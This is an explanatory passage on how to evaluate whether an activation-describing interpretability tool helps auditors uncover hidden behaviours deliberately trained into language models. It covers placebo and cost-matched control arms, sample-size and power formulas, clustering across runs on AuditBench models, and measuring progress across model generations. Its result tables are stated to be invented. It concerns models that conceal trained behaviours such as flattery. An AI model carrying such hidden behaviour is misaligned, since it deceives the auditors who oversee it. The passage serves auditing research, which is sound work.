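Suppose a company wants to show that its tool, which describes a model's activations in words, helps auditors find hidden behaviour. Before the study, it publishes the claim that investigators with the tool will find the behaviour at least 10 percentage points more often than investigators in any other group. It also fixes how many guesses each investigator gets, who judges them and which results it may exclude. In their checklist for papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly ask for claims that an experiment could refute, and for tests with the intended users in the intended setting.

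After the company stops changing the tool, a separate team trains the models. It varies the hidden behaviours and the training methods, and leaves some models with no hidden behaviour. Without these clean models, an investigator who accuses every model of flattery would seem more accurate than she is.

There are four groups, or arms. (The results are invented.)

| Arm | What the investigator gets | Behaviour found |
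|---|---|---|
| No tool | Chat with the model | 35% |
| Cheapest alternative | Chat, plus as many extra prompts as the tool's cost would buy | 41% |
| Placebo | Chat, plus the tool's output for an untrained model | 38% |
| Tool | Chat, plus the tool's output for the real model | 45% |

The company could advertise a gain of 10 points over chat. Spending the same money on more prompts would have gained 6, so the tool adds only 4 points over that alternative. The placebo accounts for 3 of the 10 points, and the other 7 depend on what the real model learned. The published claim has failed, though the tool may still be useful.

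To make the placebo, researchers randomise the weights of a copy of the model, run the tool on it and present the output in the usual format. If the tool includes a trained part, such as an SAE, they have to retrain that part on the random copy. Even a random network represents different words differently, so its output can still give hints about the text. The placebo arm measures how much an investigator gains from those hints and from having a report to read at all. The random highlights on hotel reviews served a similar purpose.

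A placebo fails if investigators recognise it. At the end of the test, the researchers should ask each investigator whether she thinks she had the real output or the placebo. If most can tell, the tool's output for a different trained model would be a better placebo.

The second arm depends on accurate accounting of costs, including people's time and the cost of building the tool for each model. Suppose training the tool for one model costs $20,000 and each use costs $5. Over 1,000 investigations of that model, the tool costs $25 per investigation, but over ten it costs $2,005. The company has to commit to one of these figures in advance, or it could make the tool look cheap by assuming heavy use. Arad and colleagues didn't compare computing costs in their competition, and they think such a comparison would help researchers choose a method.

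The bank could split its loan officers into the same four groups and show all of them the real model's answer. The first group would get nothing else, the second would get more time with each file, the third would get LIME's explanation of the real model, and the fourth would get LIME's explanation of an untrained model.

### How many trials it takes

A small study could easily miss a gain of 10 points or find one by luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each arm is roughly

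n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 35% to 45%, this is

7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 0.01 = 372

A slightly more exact formula gives 376, so the study needs about 375 independent trials per arm, or 1,500 in total. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect. A buyer would probably care most about the 4-point difference between the tool and the extra prompts, which would take about 2,400 trials per arm.

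The company has also claimed that its tool beats all three other arms. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting each difference, its chance of detecting all three could be as low as 40%. About 570 trials per arm would raise that chance to at least 80%, if the tool really is 10 points better than each of the others.

These formulas assume independent trials, but repeated runs on the same model aren't independent. Most runs will succeed if the model's secret is easy to find and fail if it is hard, as happened with different behaviours in AuditBench. More runs on the same model improve the estimate for that model but are little help in predicting results on another.

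Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

Here r is the number of runs per model, and ρ measures how much more alike two runs on the same model are than runs on different models. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if every run on a model has the same result. AuditBench's 56 models with 16 runs each give 896 investigations per tool. If ρ were 0.5 (an invented value), they would count as only about 105 independent trials. Even that is an overestimate, because the models have only 14 behaviours between them.

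The company doesn't need 1,500 new models, though, because all four arms can use the same ones. A model with an easy secret then helps every arm, so the number of models needed depends mainly on how much the tool's gain varies between models. Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 16 runs per arm on each model, about 94 models would be enough to detect an average gain of 10 points over one other arm. Unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 71, so it is better to spend money on new models than on more runs on old ones.

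That design requires about 6,000 investigations, which is realistic for AI agents because each investigation can start without any memory of the others. A human auditor who has found a model's secret can't look for it afresh with a different tool, so a study with people needs different investigators in each arm and has to allow for differences in their skill.

### Progress over several years

One successful study would show that a tool helped with one generation of models. To find out whether the field is progressing, researchers would have to repeat the study as models change, with the same budget per investigation. The number to follow is the uplift over the cheapest alternative. These figures are invented:

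| | Uplift on 2026 models | Uplift on 2028 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 tool | 10 points | 2 points |
| 2028 tool | 18 points | 12 points |

Testing each year's tool only on that year's models would show a rise from 10 points to 12. With 375 trials per arm, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so this rise could be due to chance. The full table is more encouraging because it shows that the old tool has lost most of its value on the new models, where the new tool adds 10 points more than the old one. If the budget had also grown tenfold, however, much of the improvement might have come from the extra money.

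As AI investigators improve, they may find more just by chatting, which leaves less for any tool to add. Researchers should also report the share of the remaining failures that the tool removes, as Mayne and colleagues did for explanations. They should run the comparison with an old agent to see whether the tools have improved, and with a current one to see whether anyone still needs them.

The strongest evidence of progress would be an uplift that rises with each new generation of models while the cost stays the same. A steady uplift could also be an achievement if models were becoming harder to understand. After each round, the organisers could release the old test models for tool builders to learn from and have a separate team train new ones for the next round.
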